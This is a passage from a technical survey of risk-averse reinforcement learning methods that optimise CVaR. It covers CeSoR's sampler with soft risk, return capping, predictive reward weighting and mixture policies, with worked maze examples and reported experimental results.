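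1. Draw 80 contexts from the original distribution and 320 from the current sampler.
2. Run one episode in each. Give the first 80 episodes a weight of 1 and the others a weight of D0(C)/D(C).
3. Estimate q from the 80 original episodes. Also find the beta-quantile of the sampled returns, usually with beta = 0.2, and use the higher of the two values as the threshold.
4. Refit the sampler to the weighted contexts of the episodes at or below the threshold.
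5. Update the policy with CVaR-PG at the schedule's current risk level, multiplying each episode's contribution by its weight.

The sampler uses an intermediate quantile because the tail of an ordinary batch has too few episodes to fit a distribution to. At alpha = 0.01, the tail has only four. With beta = 0.2, the fit uses at least about a fifth of the batch, and the sampler moves toward the tail in stages.

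If an agent always takes the short path through the maze, the worst fifth of episodes in the first batch are the ones with a guard, so the refit raises the guard probability to 1 and leaves the mean toll at 32. In the second batch, 336 of the 400 episodes have a guard, and the worst 80 are those with a toll above about 46. The original 5% quantile, q, corresponds to a toll of 44.4. This toll gives a slightly higher return, so q becomes the threshold. The second refit sets the mean toll to 76.4, the average toll in the tail. After two rounds, the sampler is as close to the tail as this family allows.

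Greenberg and colleagues also tested the sampler without an agent. The context was a number between 0 and 1, initially drawn uniformly, and the return was the number itself. The target was the lowest 10%, whose average is 0.05. With beta = 0.5, the sampler's average reached 0.05 within two rounds and stayed near it.

### Aiming at a moving target

The standard cross-entropy method assumes that the difficulty of each context is fixed. In reinforcement learning, both the difficulty and q change whenever the policy does. A sampler that has narrowed to a few contexts could miss new weaknesses in other contexts. In the short-path example, it would never again draw an episode without a guard.

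The 80 episodes from the original distribution, called reference samples, prevent this. They ensure that every context can still be drawn, so a later refit can undo an earlier one, and they provide a new estimate of q at every update. If the policy changes slowly compared with the sampler, the target is nearly fixed, and the sampler is known to converge to the distribution in its family closest to that target.

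The reference samples give only a rough estimate of q when alpha is very small. At alpha = 0.01, the estimate is the worst of 80 returns. That return lies below the true 0.5% quantile a third of the time and above the 2% quantile a fifth of the time.

### How much the weights cost

Suppose the sampler raises the guard probability from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves the tolls alone. An episode with a guard then has a weight of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and one without has a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2:

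| Context | Episodes out of 320 | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 192 | 1/3 | 64 |
| No guard | 128 | 2 | 256 |

The weighted totals restore the original proportions of 20% and 80%. On the short path, every tail episode has a guard, so the expected number of tail episodes rises from 16 to 48.

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because a few episodes can dominate it. The effective sample size measures this effect:

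effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted episodes that would give the same accuracy. The 48 tail episodes all have a weight of 1/3, so theirs is 48. For all 320 episodes it is 320²/533, or 192. The sampler has improved the estimate of the tail and made the estimate of the overall average worse. Greenberg and colleagues report that CeSoR used more than a fraction alpha of each batch for its policy updates, even after the schedule had reached its target.

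The reference samples limit this gain. They make up a fifth of the batch and keep a weight of 1, so they contribute a fifth of the variance of a full ordinary batch. CeSoR with exact weights can therefore cut the variance by a factor of five at most, however good the sampler is.

In the short-path example, with a guard probability of 1, a mean toll of 76.4 and equal scores in the tail, the sampler's own episodes alone would cut the variance by a factor of about 34. Including the reference samples reduces that factor to about 4.5. Treating the whole batch as one mixture, with weights of D0/(0.2 × D0 + 0.8 × D), would raise it to about 23, because a bad episode's weight would no longer depend on which of the two distributions it came from.

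Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability. The ideal weight in Proposition 1 is alpha, which is 0.05 or 0.01 in their experiments, so a good sampler will always hit the lower limit. In the same example, the exact weights of the sampled tail episodes are at most 0.21 and average 0.09, so almost all of them are raised to 0.2. An episode with a toll of 150 should have a weight of 0.03 but gets 0.2, more than six times as much.

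The agent therefore learns as if large tolls were more common than they are, which partly offsets the effect of soft risk. The limit also reduces noise, because the sampled episodes gain influence relative to the reference samples. The convergence proof for CeSoR uses exact weights, so it doesn't cover the limit.

### Results in the maze

Greenberg and colleagues compared CeSoR with CVaR-PG and a risk-neutral policy gradient on three tasks, using 400 episodes per update for each method. They ran validation episodes every ten updates and tested the version of each policy with the best validation score.

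In the Guarded Maze, only CeSoR learned the long path, which gave it a CVaR of −7, compared with −63 for the risk-neutral agent and −32 for CVaR-PG.

The sampler quickly shifted toward conditions with frequent guards and large tolls, until the average return of its episodes matched the CVaR under the original conditions. Once the agent avoided the short path, the guard no longer affected its return, and the sampler gradually shifted back to the original distribution. If the agent had gone back to the short path, the sampler could have moved to hard conditions again.

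Sampling without the schedule failed the same way CVaR-PG did. More guards give the agent even more reason to leave the short path. But an episode that reaches neither the guard nor the goal returns −32 in every context, so no choice of contexts can remove the tail barrier.

### Results in driving and server allocation

In the driving task, the agent follows another car for 30 seconds and tries to stay close without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leader picks one of five actions at random, with a 0.2% chance of an emergency brake. The agent acts twice a second, on information 0.7 seconds old. It loses points for falling behind and for leaving the lane or the road, and loses the most for collisions. The sampler controls the probabilities of the leader's five actions.

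With alpha = 0.01 and 500 updates, CeSoR's cost in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than the other methods'. CVaR-PG did worse than the risk-neutral agent even on CVaR, the quantity it was trained to improve. The risk-neutral agent had rare accidents, which CeSoR avoided by keeping a longer distance and using the accelerator and brake less. During training, the sampler made turns and emergency brakes more common, and for most of the run the average return of its episodes roughly matched the CVaR under normal conditions.

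In the third task, the agent runs between three and ten servers for one simulated hour. About three requests arrive per second. On average, a surge doubles this rate once every 72 episodes, and the rate then takes several minutes to fall back. The agent can add or remove one server per minute, and a new server takes two minutes to start. The reward penalizes both the use of servers and the time that users wait. The sampler controls the frequency of surges, and half of each batch consists of reference samples.

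At alpha = 0.01, after 100 updates, CeSoR compared with the other methods as follows:

| CeSoR's cost compared with | Average cost | Cost in the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 7% higher | 44% lower |
| CVaR-PG | 33% lower | 17% lower |

CeSoR had lower costs than CVaR-PG, which ran eight servers at all times, both in episodes with a surge and in episodes without one.

In driving and server allocation, sampling without the schedule gave a worse average and CVaR than CeSoR, but it did not collapse as it did in the maze. Combining sampling with the schedule therefore helps even where returns vary enough to avoid a flat tail.

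These results are less certain than the percentages suggest. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling episodes, so they do not measure how much the outcome would vary if the researchers repeated the training. When they reran the driving and server experiments to compare CeSoR with partial versions of it, the returns changed slightly. The evidence for the 17% advantage over CVaR-PG in server allocation is weaker than the evidence from the maze, where the gap between −7 and −32 is large and has a clear explanation.

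### Where the sampler falls short

The most basic requirement is control over the training conditions. This is easy in most simulators and sometimes possible in the real world, where a company can choose when and where its test cars drive, but not when another driver brakes. Calculating the weights also requires knowing the original distribution.

The context may also capture only part of the randomness in an episode. In the maze, the agent's movements have random errors that are not part of the context, so the sampler cannot make unlucky movements more common. It can oversample the agent's own mistakes only by oversampling the conditions that provoke them. If most bad episodes are unrelated to the context, the sampler has little to learn from and the batch stays close to an ordinary one.

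The chosen family of distributions also limits the sampler. In the short-path example, the best exponential distribution has a mean toll of 76.4, but 44% of its tolls are too small to put the episode in the tail. In the server task, the researchers wanted most training episodes to contain exactly one surge, but the sampler could change only the frequency of surges. At an average of one surge per episode, about 37% of episodes have none and 26% have two or more.

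Greenberg and colleagues tried values of beta from 0.05 to 0.3. All of them worked about equally well in the maze and the driving task, but 0.3 failed in the server task, probably because surges are rare. Only about 1.4% of the original episodes contain one, so in the first refit, episodes with a surge can make up at most about 5% of the worst 30%. With beta = 0.05, they can make up 28% of the worst 5%. This failure is easy to notice because the average return of the sampled episodes stays close to the original average.

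### Tilting every step: the Tetris experiment

Tamar and colleagues had already combined CVaR-PG with importance sampling in 2015. Their method has no context. It changes the environment's response at every step, so that bad states follow more often. If V(s') estimates the future return from state s', the new probability of moving to s' is proportional to

P(s' | s, a) × exp(−omega × V(s'))

At omega = 0 the environment is unchanged, and larger values make it harsher. This method uses V to find transitions that lead to bad states, rather than actions that lead to good ones as an ordinary agent would.

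In their Tetris experiment, this method more than doubled the speed of learning. They took V from the preferences the policy already computes to choose its moves, and chose omega by minimising the estimated variance of the gradient on games played by the initial policy. Greenberg and colleagues object that this approach has no systematic way to control how pessimistic the sampling becomes. Their own sampler compares its returns with q at every update.

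Minimising the variance is in one respect a better goal than matching the tail, because the least noisy sampler would favour episodes far below the quantile over those just below it. It would draw each episode in proportion to its original probability times the size of X. The cross-entropy method targets the tail as a whole, but its refit is usually a simple average, whereas the method of Tamar and colleagues needs a separate numerical optimisation.

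Changing every step makes the importance weight a product over all steps. The Tetris games can last 1,000 steps. If the original and modified probabilities differed by 1% at each step, always in the same direction, the weight would differ from 1 by a factor of about 21,000. In the driving task, the product has only 20 terms. Changing every step also requires control over the simulator's transition probabilities, not just its initial settings.

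### Sampling hard examples from a dataset

The same problem arises in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples and CVaR is the average loss on the hardest ones. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) treats training as a game between a sampler, which chooses examples to maximize the loss, and a learner, which updates the model to minimize it. Like the adversary in the earlier proof of the CVaR gradient, the sampler can raise any example's probability by a factor of at most 1/alpha, so its best strategy is to sample uniformly from the hardest fraction alpha of the examples.

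At the start, the sampler picks all examples with equal probability, so the learner minimises the average loss. The sampler then gradually picks high-loss examples more often. This resembles soft risk, except that the pace depends on the observed losses instead of a preset schedule.

The learner uses no importance weights because, once the sampler has found the hardest examples, the average loss on the examples it picks is already the CVaR. Weights would cancel the sampler's emphasis on those examples. Ordinary CVaR training gives most examples a gradient of zero and multiplies the gradients of the rest by 1/alpha, so Curi and colleagues had to use much smaller learning rates for it. In one of their tests, the adaptive sampler reached 85% accuracy on the training set after 7 passes through the data. Training on the average loss took 9 passes, and ordinary CVaR training never exceeded 70%.

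Recent work outside reinforcement learning also studies importance sampling for CVaR. *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) considers methods that save effort by using small samples far from the optimum and larger ones near it. For CVaR, the variance of the gradient typically grows as the tail gets smaller, so the sample size has to grow faster, which removes much of the saving. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) samples from the adversary's distribution, much as Curi and colleagues do.

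Bourigault and colleagues estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy, and their method faces the same problem that reference samples solve in CeSoR. A short pilot run can miss a rare but severe outcome, and the method would then allocate too few queries to the part of the process that causes it. To guard against this, they average the targeted allocation with one based on how often the policy visits each part. With a large enough budget, the averaged allocation has at most twice the mean squared error of the best possible allocation. On a small gridworld called CliffWalking, the method without this safeguard had 76% lower error than running complete episodes with the same budget.

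### Hard tasks instead of bad episodes

In supervised learning, changing the model changes the losses but not the probabilities of the examples, an advantage that CVaR-PG lacks. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) recovers this advantage in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, such as walking with a heavier body. It averages the return within each task and then maximises the CVaR of these averages over all tasks.

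This removes the need for the quantile baseline. When the policy changes, some tasks still enter the worst fraction alpha and others leave it. Task probabilities do not depend on theta, so the share that enters equals the share that leaves. These tasks are at the edge of the tail and have the same average return, so the exchange does not affect CVaR to first order. The gradient is then an ordinary policy gradient over the hard tasks, and any constant baseline or ordinary critic is valid.

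Taking the CVaR over tasks instead of episodes also removes the tail barrier in the Guarded Maze. If each combination of guard and toll is a task, an agent that reaches the goal by the long path in half of its episodes and fails in the other half has an average return of −15 in every task. The CVaR over tasks is therefore also −15, and it rises with every failure the agent avoids, while the CVaR over episodes stays at −32.

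However, this method optimizes a different objective, which ignores bad luck within a task. If the agent fails at random in 6% of episodes, its CVaR over tasks is about 0, although its worst 5% of episodes all return −32. This may be acceptable for a robot that must cope with every body weight, but it is less suitable when a single failure is dangerous.

The paper's main algorithm, RoML, finds hard tasks with the same cross-entropy sampler, but estimates q from the whole weighted batch instead of the reference samples alone. It then passes every sampled episode to an existing learning algorithm and uses no importance weights in the policy update. RoML therefore maximises the average return over the sampler's tasks, which matches the CVaR objective only as closely as the sampled tasks match the tail.

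The researchers added RoML to two existing algorithms, VariBAD and PEARL. They ran 18 experiments with simulated robots at alpha = 0.05, with 30 training runs each. RoML had a higher CVaR than the original algorithm in all 18. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 17%, the latter for a running robot whose body mass varied. The average return also rose slightly in five experiments.

A simpler version, which runs ordinary tasks and trains only on the worst 5%, did not learn in any of the six environments with the running robot. In the one with varying mass, its CVaR was 38, compared with 1,072 for VariBAD and 1,259 for VariBAD with RoML. The simpler version has an unbiased gradient and can use a critic, but these were not enough for it to learn. The researchers suggest that discarding 95% of each batch left too little data. CeSoR, run on top of PPO, also had a lower CVaR than VariBAD in these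 six environments, probably because it was not designed for agents that must adapt to an unknown task.

The sampler also has to keep adapting. In another comparison, the researchers replaced it with one that ran 100 ordinary tasks, kept the five with the lowest returns and drew only from those for the rest of training. The resulting agents had a lower CVaR than RoML's in all four environments tested, and a lower CVaR than unmodified VariBAD's in three of them.

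## Capped returns and other per-step rewards for the tail

CeSoR needs control over the training conditions. *Return Capping* proposes a change that needs none. The learner runs ordinary episodes, replaces each return R with min(R, C), where C is a ceiling or cap, and maximises the average:

E[ min(R, C) ]

Any standard risk-neutral algorithm can do this. If the cap is right, the policy with the best capped average also has the best CVaR.

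### Why the right cap gives the right policy

Let π* be a policy with the highest possible CVaR, and let C be its alpha-quantile. Take any policy π and split its episodes into the worst fraction alpha and the rest. Capping can only lower a return, so the worst fraction contributes at most alpha × CVaR(π) to the capped average. No capped return exceeds C, so the rest contribute at most (1 − alpha) × C. Therefore

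E[min(R, C)] ≤ alpha × CVaR(π) + (1 − alpha) × C ≤ alpha × CVaR(π*) + (1 − alpha) × C

The policy π* reaches the upper limit. Its worst episodes return C or less, so the cap doesn't change them, and its other episodes all return at least C. Any policy π that maximises the capped average must therefore reach the limit too. Both inequalities then become equalities, and the second gives CVaR(π) = CVaR(π*).

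The proof requires the quantile of a policy that the learner has not found yet. The Rockafellar–Uryasev form bounds how much CVaR is lost when C is a wrong guess at that quantile. For a fixed C, maximising the capped average also maximises C − E[(C − R)^+]/alpha, which never exceeds the policy's CVaR. If C is e points too low, this expression for π* is at most e points below the best CVaR, so the maximising policy's CVaR is also at most e points below the best. If C is e points too high, the loss can be as large as e × (1/alpha − 1), or 19e points at alpha = 0.05. A low guess is therefore safer, at least for a learner that always finds the true maximum.

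### Estimating the cap

In practice the cap follows the quantile of the current policy. After each update, the algorithm moves the cap part of the way towards the alpha-quantile of the latest batch, then applies a minimum:

C ← C + eta × (batch quantile − C)

C ← max(C, minimum cap)

The experiments used a step size eta between 0.2 and 0.8. If the policy hardly changes between updates, the standard deviation of the moving average is a third of that of a single batch's estimate when eta = 0.2, and 82% of it when eta = 0.8.

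The minimum is there to prevent vanishing gradients. It must not exceed the quantile of π*, or the cap could never come down to the right value. The CVaR of any policy at all is a valid minimum, because

CVaR(any policy) ≤ CVaR(π*) ≤ quantile of π*

The quantile of an arbitrary policy would not work. In the Guarded Maze at alpha = 0.25, the short path's quantile is 10.4, its return when no toll is charged. This is well above the roughly 2 points the long path earns, even though the short path's CVaR is only −15.2.

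The researchers compared three minimums in each of five environments: the betting game, a car-routing task, two versions of the Guarded Maze without the limit on step penalties, and Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The lowest minimum usually comes from a policy that does nothing useful, but in the routing task it comes from a random policy. The highest is the ideal value from the proof.

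| Environment | alpha | From a do-nothing or random policy | CVaR of the risk-neutral policy | Quantile of the CVaR-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting game | 0.2 | 0 | −16 | 16 |
| Car routing | 0.05 | −256 | 6 | 27 |
| Continuous maze | 0.05 | −151 | −54 | −3.7 |
| Discrete maze | 0.2 | −90 | −40 | −4 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.2 | −128 | 200 | 270 |

In the mazes, the lowest minimum is about ten points above the return of an agent that never reaches the goal. The proof does not cover this margin. The researchers argue that a task worth training for should have some policy that beats doing nothing, so a cap slightly above the return from doing nothing should be valid.

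### Splitting the capped return into steps

The capped return is a single number that the learner knows only when the episode ends. To spread it over the episode, let R_t be the sum of the rewards up to step t. The adjusted reward for that step is

min(R_t, C) − min(R_(t−1), C)

Suppose C is 10 and the running totals after three steps are 4, 12 and 7. The original rewards were 4, 8 and −5, and the adjusted rewards are 4, 6 and −3, because the agent gets no credit for the two points above the cap and no penalty for losing them. The adjusted rewards add up to 7, the capped return. If the cap is negative, the sum differs from the capped return by the constant C, which does not affect the choice of policy.

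Adjusted rewards help identify the action that caused a loss. In the earlier maze example, the agent pays a toll of 80 on its third step, walks to the goal and finishes at −70. With C = −34, its adjusted rewards are 0 for each of the first two steps, −49 for the third, −1 for each of the next three and +16 for reaching the goal. CVaR-PG would instead multiply every score in the episode by the same shortfall of 36.

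An older approach gives the agent no reward until the last step and then penalizes it for the whole shortfall, which makes the reward sparse, as Luo and Delage note. A low cap has a similar effect on the adjusted rewards. With C = −151, an agent that wanders through the maze until time runs out gets zero reward for 151 steps and then loses one point on each of the last ten. The experiments also discount future rewards by 1% per step, so at the start of the episode those ten points count for about two.

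Each adjusted reward depends on the running total, so the state includes that total. A critic can then predict future adjusted rewards in the usual way. It trains on every episode, not just the worst ones, so it avoids the selection bias of CVaR-PPO.

### Where the gain comes from

*Return Capping* attributes its sample efficiency to using all episodes instead of discarding most of them, but this can't be the whole explanation. When the cap equals the current policy's alpha-quantile, the expected gradient is the CVaR gradient multiplied by alpha, so the method has the same local optima and flat regions as CVaR-PG. In that case, using the other episodes only changes the baseline, which often does little to reduce noise.

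The moving average moves the cap towards this value. Any further advantage must come from the critic, the per-step rewards or the minimum cap.

With a cap C above the alpha-quantile, the gradient uses a wider tail of episodes. If C is the alpha'-quantile of the current policy's returns, the gradient of the average capped return is alpha' times the gradient of CVaR at level alpha'. Soft risk uses the same gradient, without the factor alpha', when its schedule reaches alpha'. Soft risk lowers alpha' on a schedule, whereas with a fixed cap alpha' is the share of episodes that return C or less, so it falls as the policy improves.

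In the continuous maze with a minimum cap of −151, an agent that fails in 90% of episodes trains at a risk level of about 0.9, and one that fails in half of them trains at about 0.5. Once failures are rarer than 5%, the batch quantile rises above the minimum, and the moving average gradually brings the level back to the target of 0.05. The risk level therefore can't fall below the failure rate. Soft risk can run into a tail barrier when its level does. A failed episode's capped return is ten points below a toll-free success's, so the agent always has an incentive to fail less often.

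### Results in the mazes

The researchers ran each method six times in the continuous maze and counted what the agents learned:

| Method | Long path | Short path | Never reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| CVaR-PG | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If return capping and CVaR-PPO were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time, so six runs are too few to tell which is more reliable. Return capping's advantage over CVaR-PG is much clearer.

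In the discrete maze, the safe path takes 14 steps and the short one takes 6. CVaR-PPO consistently found the safe path, but return capping needed only about half as many steps of experience to do so. The risk level was 0.2, so CVaR-PPO kept four times as large a share of its episodes as in the continuous maze.

Results in both mazes were very sensitive to the minimum cap. The ideal value from the proof did worst, and agents trained with it settled on the short path. The objective still favors the long path, which at C = −3.7 loses nothing relative to the cap, while the short path loses about four points on average. The researchers think exploration is the problem, because the agent finds the simpler short path first and then stops looking.

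The earlier hand calculation for the short path makes this more concrete. The table gives the short path's average capped return in the continuous maze, and the longest route around the guard that would still beat it:

| Cap | Short path's capped average | Longest safe route that beats it |
|---|---|---|
| −3.7 | −7.8 | 23 steps |
| −54 | −54.9 | 70 steps |
| −151 | −151.04 | any that reaches the goal in time |

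An untrained agent moves almost at random, so its first successful detours are likely to be long. Under the highest cap, a 40-step detour scores much lower than the short path, so the agent learns to avoid the detour. Under the lowest cap, every detour that reaches the goal gets full credit, so the agent can find the safe route first and shorten it later.

The penalty for the short path is then only 0.04 points per episode. It grows as the moving average raises the cap, reaching 1.6 points at C = −34. Luo and Delage later tested return capping with the ideal cap in their own maze, and some runs again missed the safe path.

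So the minimum that works best in the mazes is far from the one in the proof. The proof shows which policy is best for a given cap, but not whether gradual learning will reach it.

### Betting, car routing and Lunar Lander

A risk-neutral player in the betting game stakes everything on every bet. This gains 252 tokens on average but loses all 16 initial tokens in 74% of games. The best policy for CVaR at alpha = 0.2 has a quantile of 16, so its target is double the initial tokens.

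Return capping beat both CVaR-PG and CVaR-PPO here with all three minimums, and did best with the ideal value. The lowest minimum, −16, never raises the cap above the quantile, because a player can't lose more than 16 tokens. Return capping's advantage with that minimum must therefore come from the critic, the per-step rewards and the smoothing of the quantile.

The main comparison used a minimum cap of 0, the return of a player who never bets. This minimum does not prevent excessive caution, because never betting is already the best policy when the cap is 0. The method therefore has to raise the cap before the agent stops betting. A player who always stakes an eighth of its tokens has a 20% quantile of about 3.6, so an agent that bets this way for long enough will raise the cap above 0.

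In the routing task, a car crosses a network of highways, main roads, streets and lanes to earn 80 points at its destination. Each road deducts one of three amounts, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A highway deducts 1, 2 or 18 points, while a lane deducts 7, 7 or 8. The highway deducts less on average, 6.4 points against 7.3, but the amount is much less predictable.

CVaR-PPO and return capping learned about equally fast here, CVaR-PG took much longer, and the choice of minimum made little difference. Two of the eight CVaR-PPO runs never learned to reach the destination, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison to make it more representative. They describe these failures as a sign that return capping may be more robust, but two failures in eight runs could easily be chance.

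The hardest test for the method was Lunar Lander, modified to give a random bonus for landing on the right. The bonus has a mean of 70 points and a standard deviation of 100. If landing on the left returns about 270, landing on the right returns 340 on average, but the worst fifth of right landings average only 340 − 140 = 200. A risk-neutral agent should therefore land on the right and a risk-averse one on the left.

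With the low minimum of −128, agents did not consistently learn the best policy. A cap at that level gives a good landing no more credit than any other episode that returns at least −128. In the maze, though, the low cap separated success from failure. For the landing task, the researchers instead used 200, the CVaR of the risk-neutral policy. To find that value, they first had to train the risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 steps on top of the 1.5 million for the main training.

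With this minimum, return capping learned to land on the left without being too cautious. CVaR-PPO also learned to land on the left but then stopped improving. The researchers attribute this plateau to blindness to success. CVaR-PG never found a successful policy.

Methods that discard episodes need larger batches, so the researchers fairly compared all methods by total experience and let the CVaR baselines make fewer, larger updates where that worked better. In the routing task, return capping made 400 updates of 1,000 steps each, and CVaR-PG made 66 updates of 6,000 steps each. But the researchers did not test soft risk or CeSoR. They also did not run the mazes with the critic and with the cap at the exact quantile, which would have shown how much the minimum contributes.

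### Weighting rewards by the predicted tail

The predictive CVaR policy gradient of Kim and Min also turns the tail objective into rewards for single steps, but it changes their weight instead of capping their sum. For continuous returns, alpha × CVaR is the average of R over all episodes, counting episodes above the quantile as zero. Writing R as a sum of rewards r_t gives

alpha × CVaR = E[ sum over t of r_t × 1(R ≤ q) ]

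The method replaces the indicator with p_t, its expected value given everything up to and including that reward and the next state:

alpha × CVaR = E[ sum over t of r_t × p_t ]

The two averages are equal because p_t is the average of the indicator over all the ways the episode could continue.

Kim and Min show that if the policy depends only on the current state, p_t can be predicted from just the step number, the next state and the distance between the running total and q. The same function works for any q, so it doesn't have to be relearned from scratch when q changes. After each episode, the algorithm updates the estimate of q, the prediction model and the policy together.

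On the short path of the maze, the first two steps have a weight of about 0.05, because one episode in 20 ends in the tail. If the agent then pays a toll of 80, the toll and all later rewards have a weight of 1. If it meets no guard, the later rewards, including the 16 points for reaching the goal, have a weight of 0. The learner uses every episode but learns almost nothing from successful ones like this.

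### What the weights leave out

If the predictions are exact, the basic version of this gradient multiplies the score of each action in a tail episode by the sum of the rewards from that action onwards. The CVaR gradient multiplies it by R − q instead, which also includes the rewards before the action and subtracts q.

For the move that leads to the toll of 80, the later rewards add up to −68, while R − q is −36. Over all tolls in the tail, the basic version penalizes this move about twice as much as it should. If the reward for reaching the goal were 100 points higher, R − q would stay the same, but the later rewards would add up to +32 and the update would encourage the agent to meet the guard. CVaR-PG avoids this error by subtracting the quantile.

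The correction terms are supposed to repair it, but they need the right multipliers. In a one-step problem, the multiplier on the quantile's correction has to equal the quantile. Kim and Min set both multipliers to 0.3 in one experiment and to 0 in the other. They prove that their gradient estimate is unbiased when q and the prediction model are held fixed, but this does not make it unbiased for CVaR.

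Tied returns cause another error. If some episodes return exactly q, the reweighted average can differ from alpha × CVaR by up to |q| × P(R = q). When half of all episodes return q = −32, this bound is 16 points, which is ten times the magnitude of alpha × CVaR at alpha = 0.05.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that the variance of the whole gradient will fall, because the rewards in an episode are correlated. It guarantees only that each weighted reward has no more variance than the same reward with the yes-or-no indicator. In the first experiment, the variance of the whole gradient did fall.

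That experiment is a version of blackjack. The agent repeatedly draws a number between 0 and 4 and can stop at any time. It keeps the sum unless it goes over 21, which costs about 30 points. The policy has one parameter, the total at which the agent becomes more likely to stop than to continue. At alpha = 0.1, the best value is about 14.2, while the risk-neutral optimum is between 16 and 17. The researchers measured the variance of the gradient at both settings:

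| Stopping point | Predictive method | Same method without predictions | CVaR-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral optimum | 33.7 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| CVaR optimum | 6.7 | 24.0 | 24.7 |

The predictions cut the variance to about a third at one setting and a quarter at the other. The predictive method also reached the right stopping point sooner than the other two. The missing part of the gradient probably does little harm in this game, because the running total is usually fairly close to the quantile, about 9 to 11 points, when the agent decides whether to stop.

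In the second experiment, agents traded a pair of stocks every ten minutes, using 990 days of real prices. They trained on the first 330 days and then updated their strategies every other day using the latest ten days of prices. The objective combined the average return with a smaller term for CVaR at alpha = 0.2. The predictive method earned the highest cumulative return, ahead of CVaR-PG, a risk-neutral agent and the version without predictions.

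This is weak evidence about risk. Kim and Min report profits rather than their CVaR, and they test only one pair of stocks in one period. They also use a batch size of one day for every method, and in standard CVaR-PG a single episode is its own quantile, so it has zero weight.

### Learning action values from the tail

Kim and Min tested their Q-learning version in two small problems at alpha = 0.1. These are the CVaRs of the resulting policies, with the best possible values for comparison:

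| Problem | Risk-neutral | Predictive Q-learning | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.96 | 2.45 | 2.50 |
| Grid with obstacles | −58.37 | −55.84 | −53.34 |

The method closed about 90% of the gap in the decision tree and half of it in the grid. It also learned more steadily than an earlier version of CVaR Q-learning that assigns the whole shortfall at the end of the episode.

This version adds a form of exploration that resembles soft risk. The agent chooses its actions according to a budget, the return it still needs to stay out of the tail. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws this budget at random near its current best estimate, so the agent is bolder in some episodes and more cautious in others. The spread shrinks to zero over training.

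In the grid, agents that started from scratch failed to find a good route with or without random budgets, which Kim and Min attribute to blindness to success. Agents that first trained on episodes from a risk-neutral policy found safer routes, and did so faster and more consistently with random budgets.

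## Mixture policies and quantile gradients

Return capping and the predictive method change the rewards so that CVaR training resembles ordinary reinforcement learning. Two other methods keep CVaR-PG as it is and add a second learner that can use all the data. Luo and colleagues add a risk-neutral policy, and Luo and Delage add a critic that predicts the quantiles of the return.

### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

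Luo and colleagues argue that many tasks call for caution in only some states. A driver on a nearly empty highway, for example, just has to follow the road. They therefore build the policy from two parts:

π(a | s) = w(s) × π'(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) × πn(a | s)

Here πn is a risk-neutral policy, π' is an adjustable policy, and w(s) is a learned weight between 0 and 1. In each state, the agent follows the adjustable policy with probability w(s) and the risk-neutral policy otherwise.

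CVaR-PG trains the weight and the adjustable policy. The algorithm also stores every episode the agent runs, good or bad, and uses them to train the risk-neutral policy πn by implicit Q-learning. This is an offline method, so it learns from stored data instead of new episodes. It estimates how much better each stored action was than the usual choice in that state, and trains πn to imitate the better ones. CVaR-PG can't reuse old episodes this way, because without importance weights its gradient is correct only for episodes from the current policy. Soft risk also learns from good episodes, but only those in the latest batch.

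The update for the weight depends on which part was more likely to choose the action. If w is a sigmoid function of a parameter x, the score on x is

w(1 − w) × (π' − πn) / π

where all three probabilities refer to the action the agent took. Suppose that in some state πn always goes right, π' gives each of four moves a probability of one quarter, and w is one half. The agent goes right with probability 0.625, and the score on x is then −0.3. If the episode ends in the tail with a CVaR-PG weight of −10, it adds +3 to the gradient for x. The agent will therefore rely more on the adjustable policy in that state.

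### How the mixture lifts the tail

The maze in these experiments is a 6 by 6 grid. The agent loses one point per step and gets 10 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The shortest path takes nine steps and crosses a risky square, whose reward has a standard deviation of 30. A safe path takes eleven steps. By a hand calculation, the short path returns 2 on average but has a CVaR of about −51 at alpha = 0.1. The safe path always returns 0, and an agent that reaches neither the goal nor the risky square gets −100.

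In this maze, a random policy's returns have a flat tail at −100, but the mixture avoids this from the start. If w begins at one half and πn takes the shortest path, half of the agent's moves bring it closer to the goal, while the random moves roughly cancel out. The agent then reaches the goal in about 18 steps on average, so it would very rarely run out of time. Most of the tail consists of episodes in which the risky square gave a large penalty, and their returns all differ. Luo and colleagues plotted the returns of such a mixture early in training and found that the flat tail was gone.

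The mixture then has very little to unlearn, because the risk-neutral policy already prefers the right move in almost every state along the safe path except the first. After training, w was high only around the starting square, and the agent mostly followed the risk-neutral policy once it had moved away.

In a mixture policy, CVaR-PG can override the risk-neutral policy in some states and keep it in others. Risk-neutral pre-training instead gives the agent a single policy, which CVaR-PG then has to change.

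### What the experiments found

The researchers supplied a precomputed risk-neutral policy in the maze, but the agent had to learn one in the other environments. Three of these use MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. There, the agent balances a pendulum on a cart, runs as a two-legged robot (HalfCheetah), or runs as a four-legged one (Ant). In each environment, the researchers added zero-mean noise to the reward in one region, so a risk-averse agent should avoid that region. The last column shows how few episodes can affect a CVaR-PG update. The count excludes the episode at the quantile because its weight is zero.

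| Environment | alpha | Episodes per update | Episodes with an effect, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.1 | 50 | 4 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.1 | 30 | 2 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.2 | 30 | 5 |
| HalfCheetah and Ant | 0.2 | 15 | 2 |

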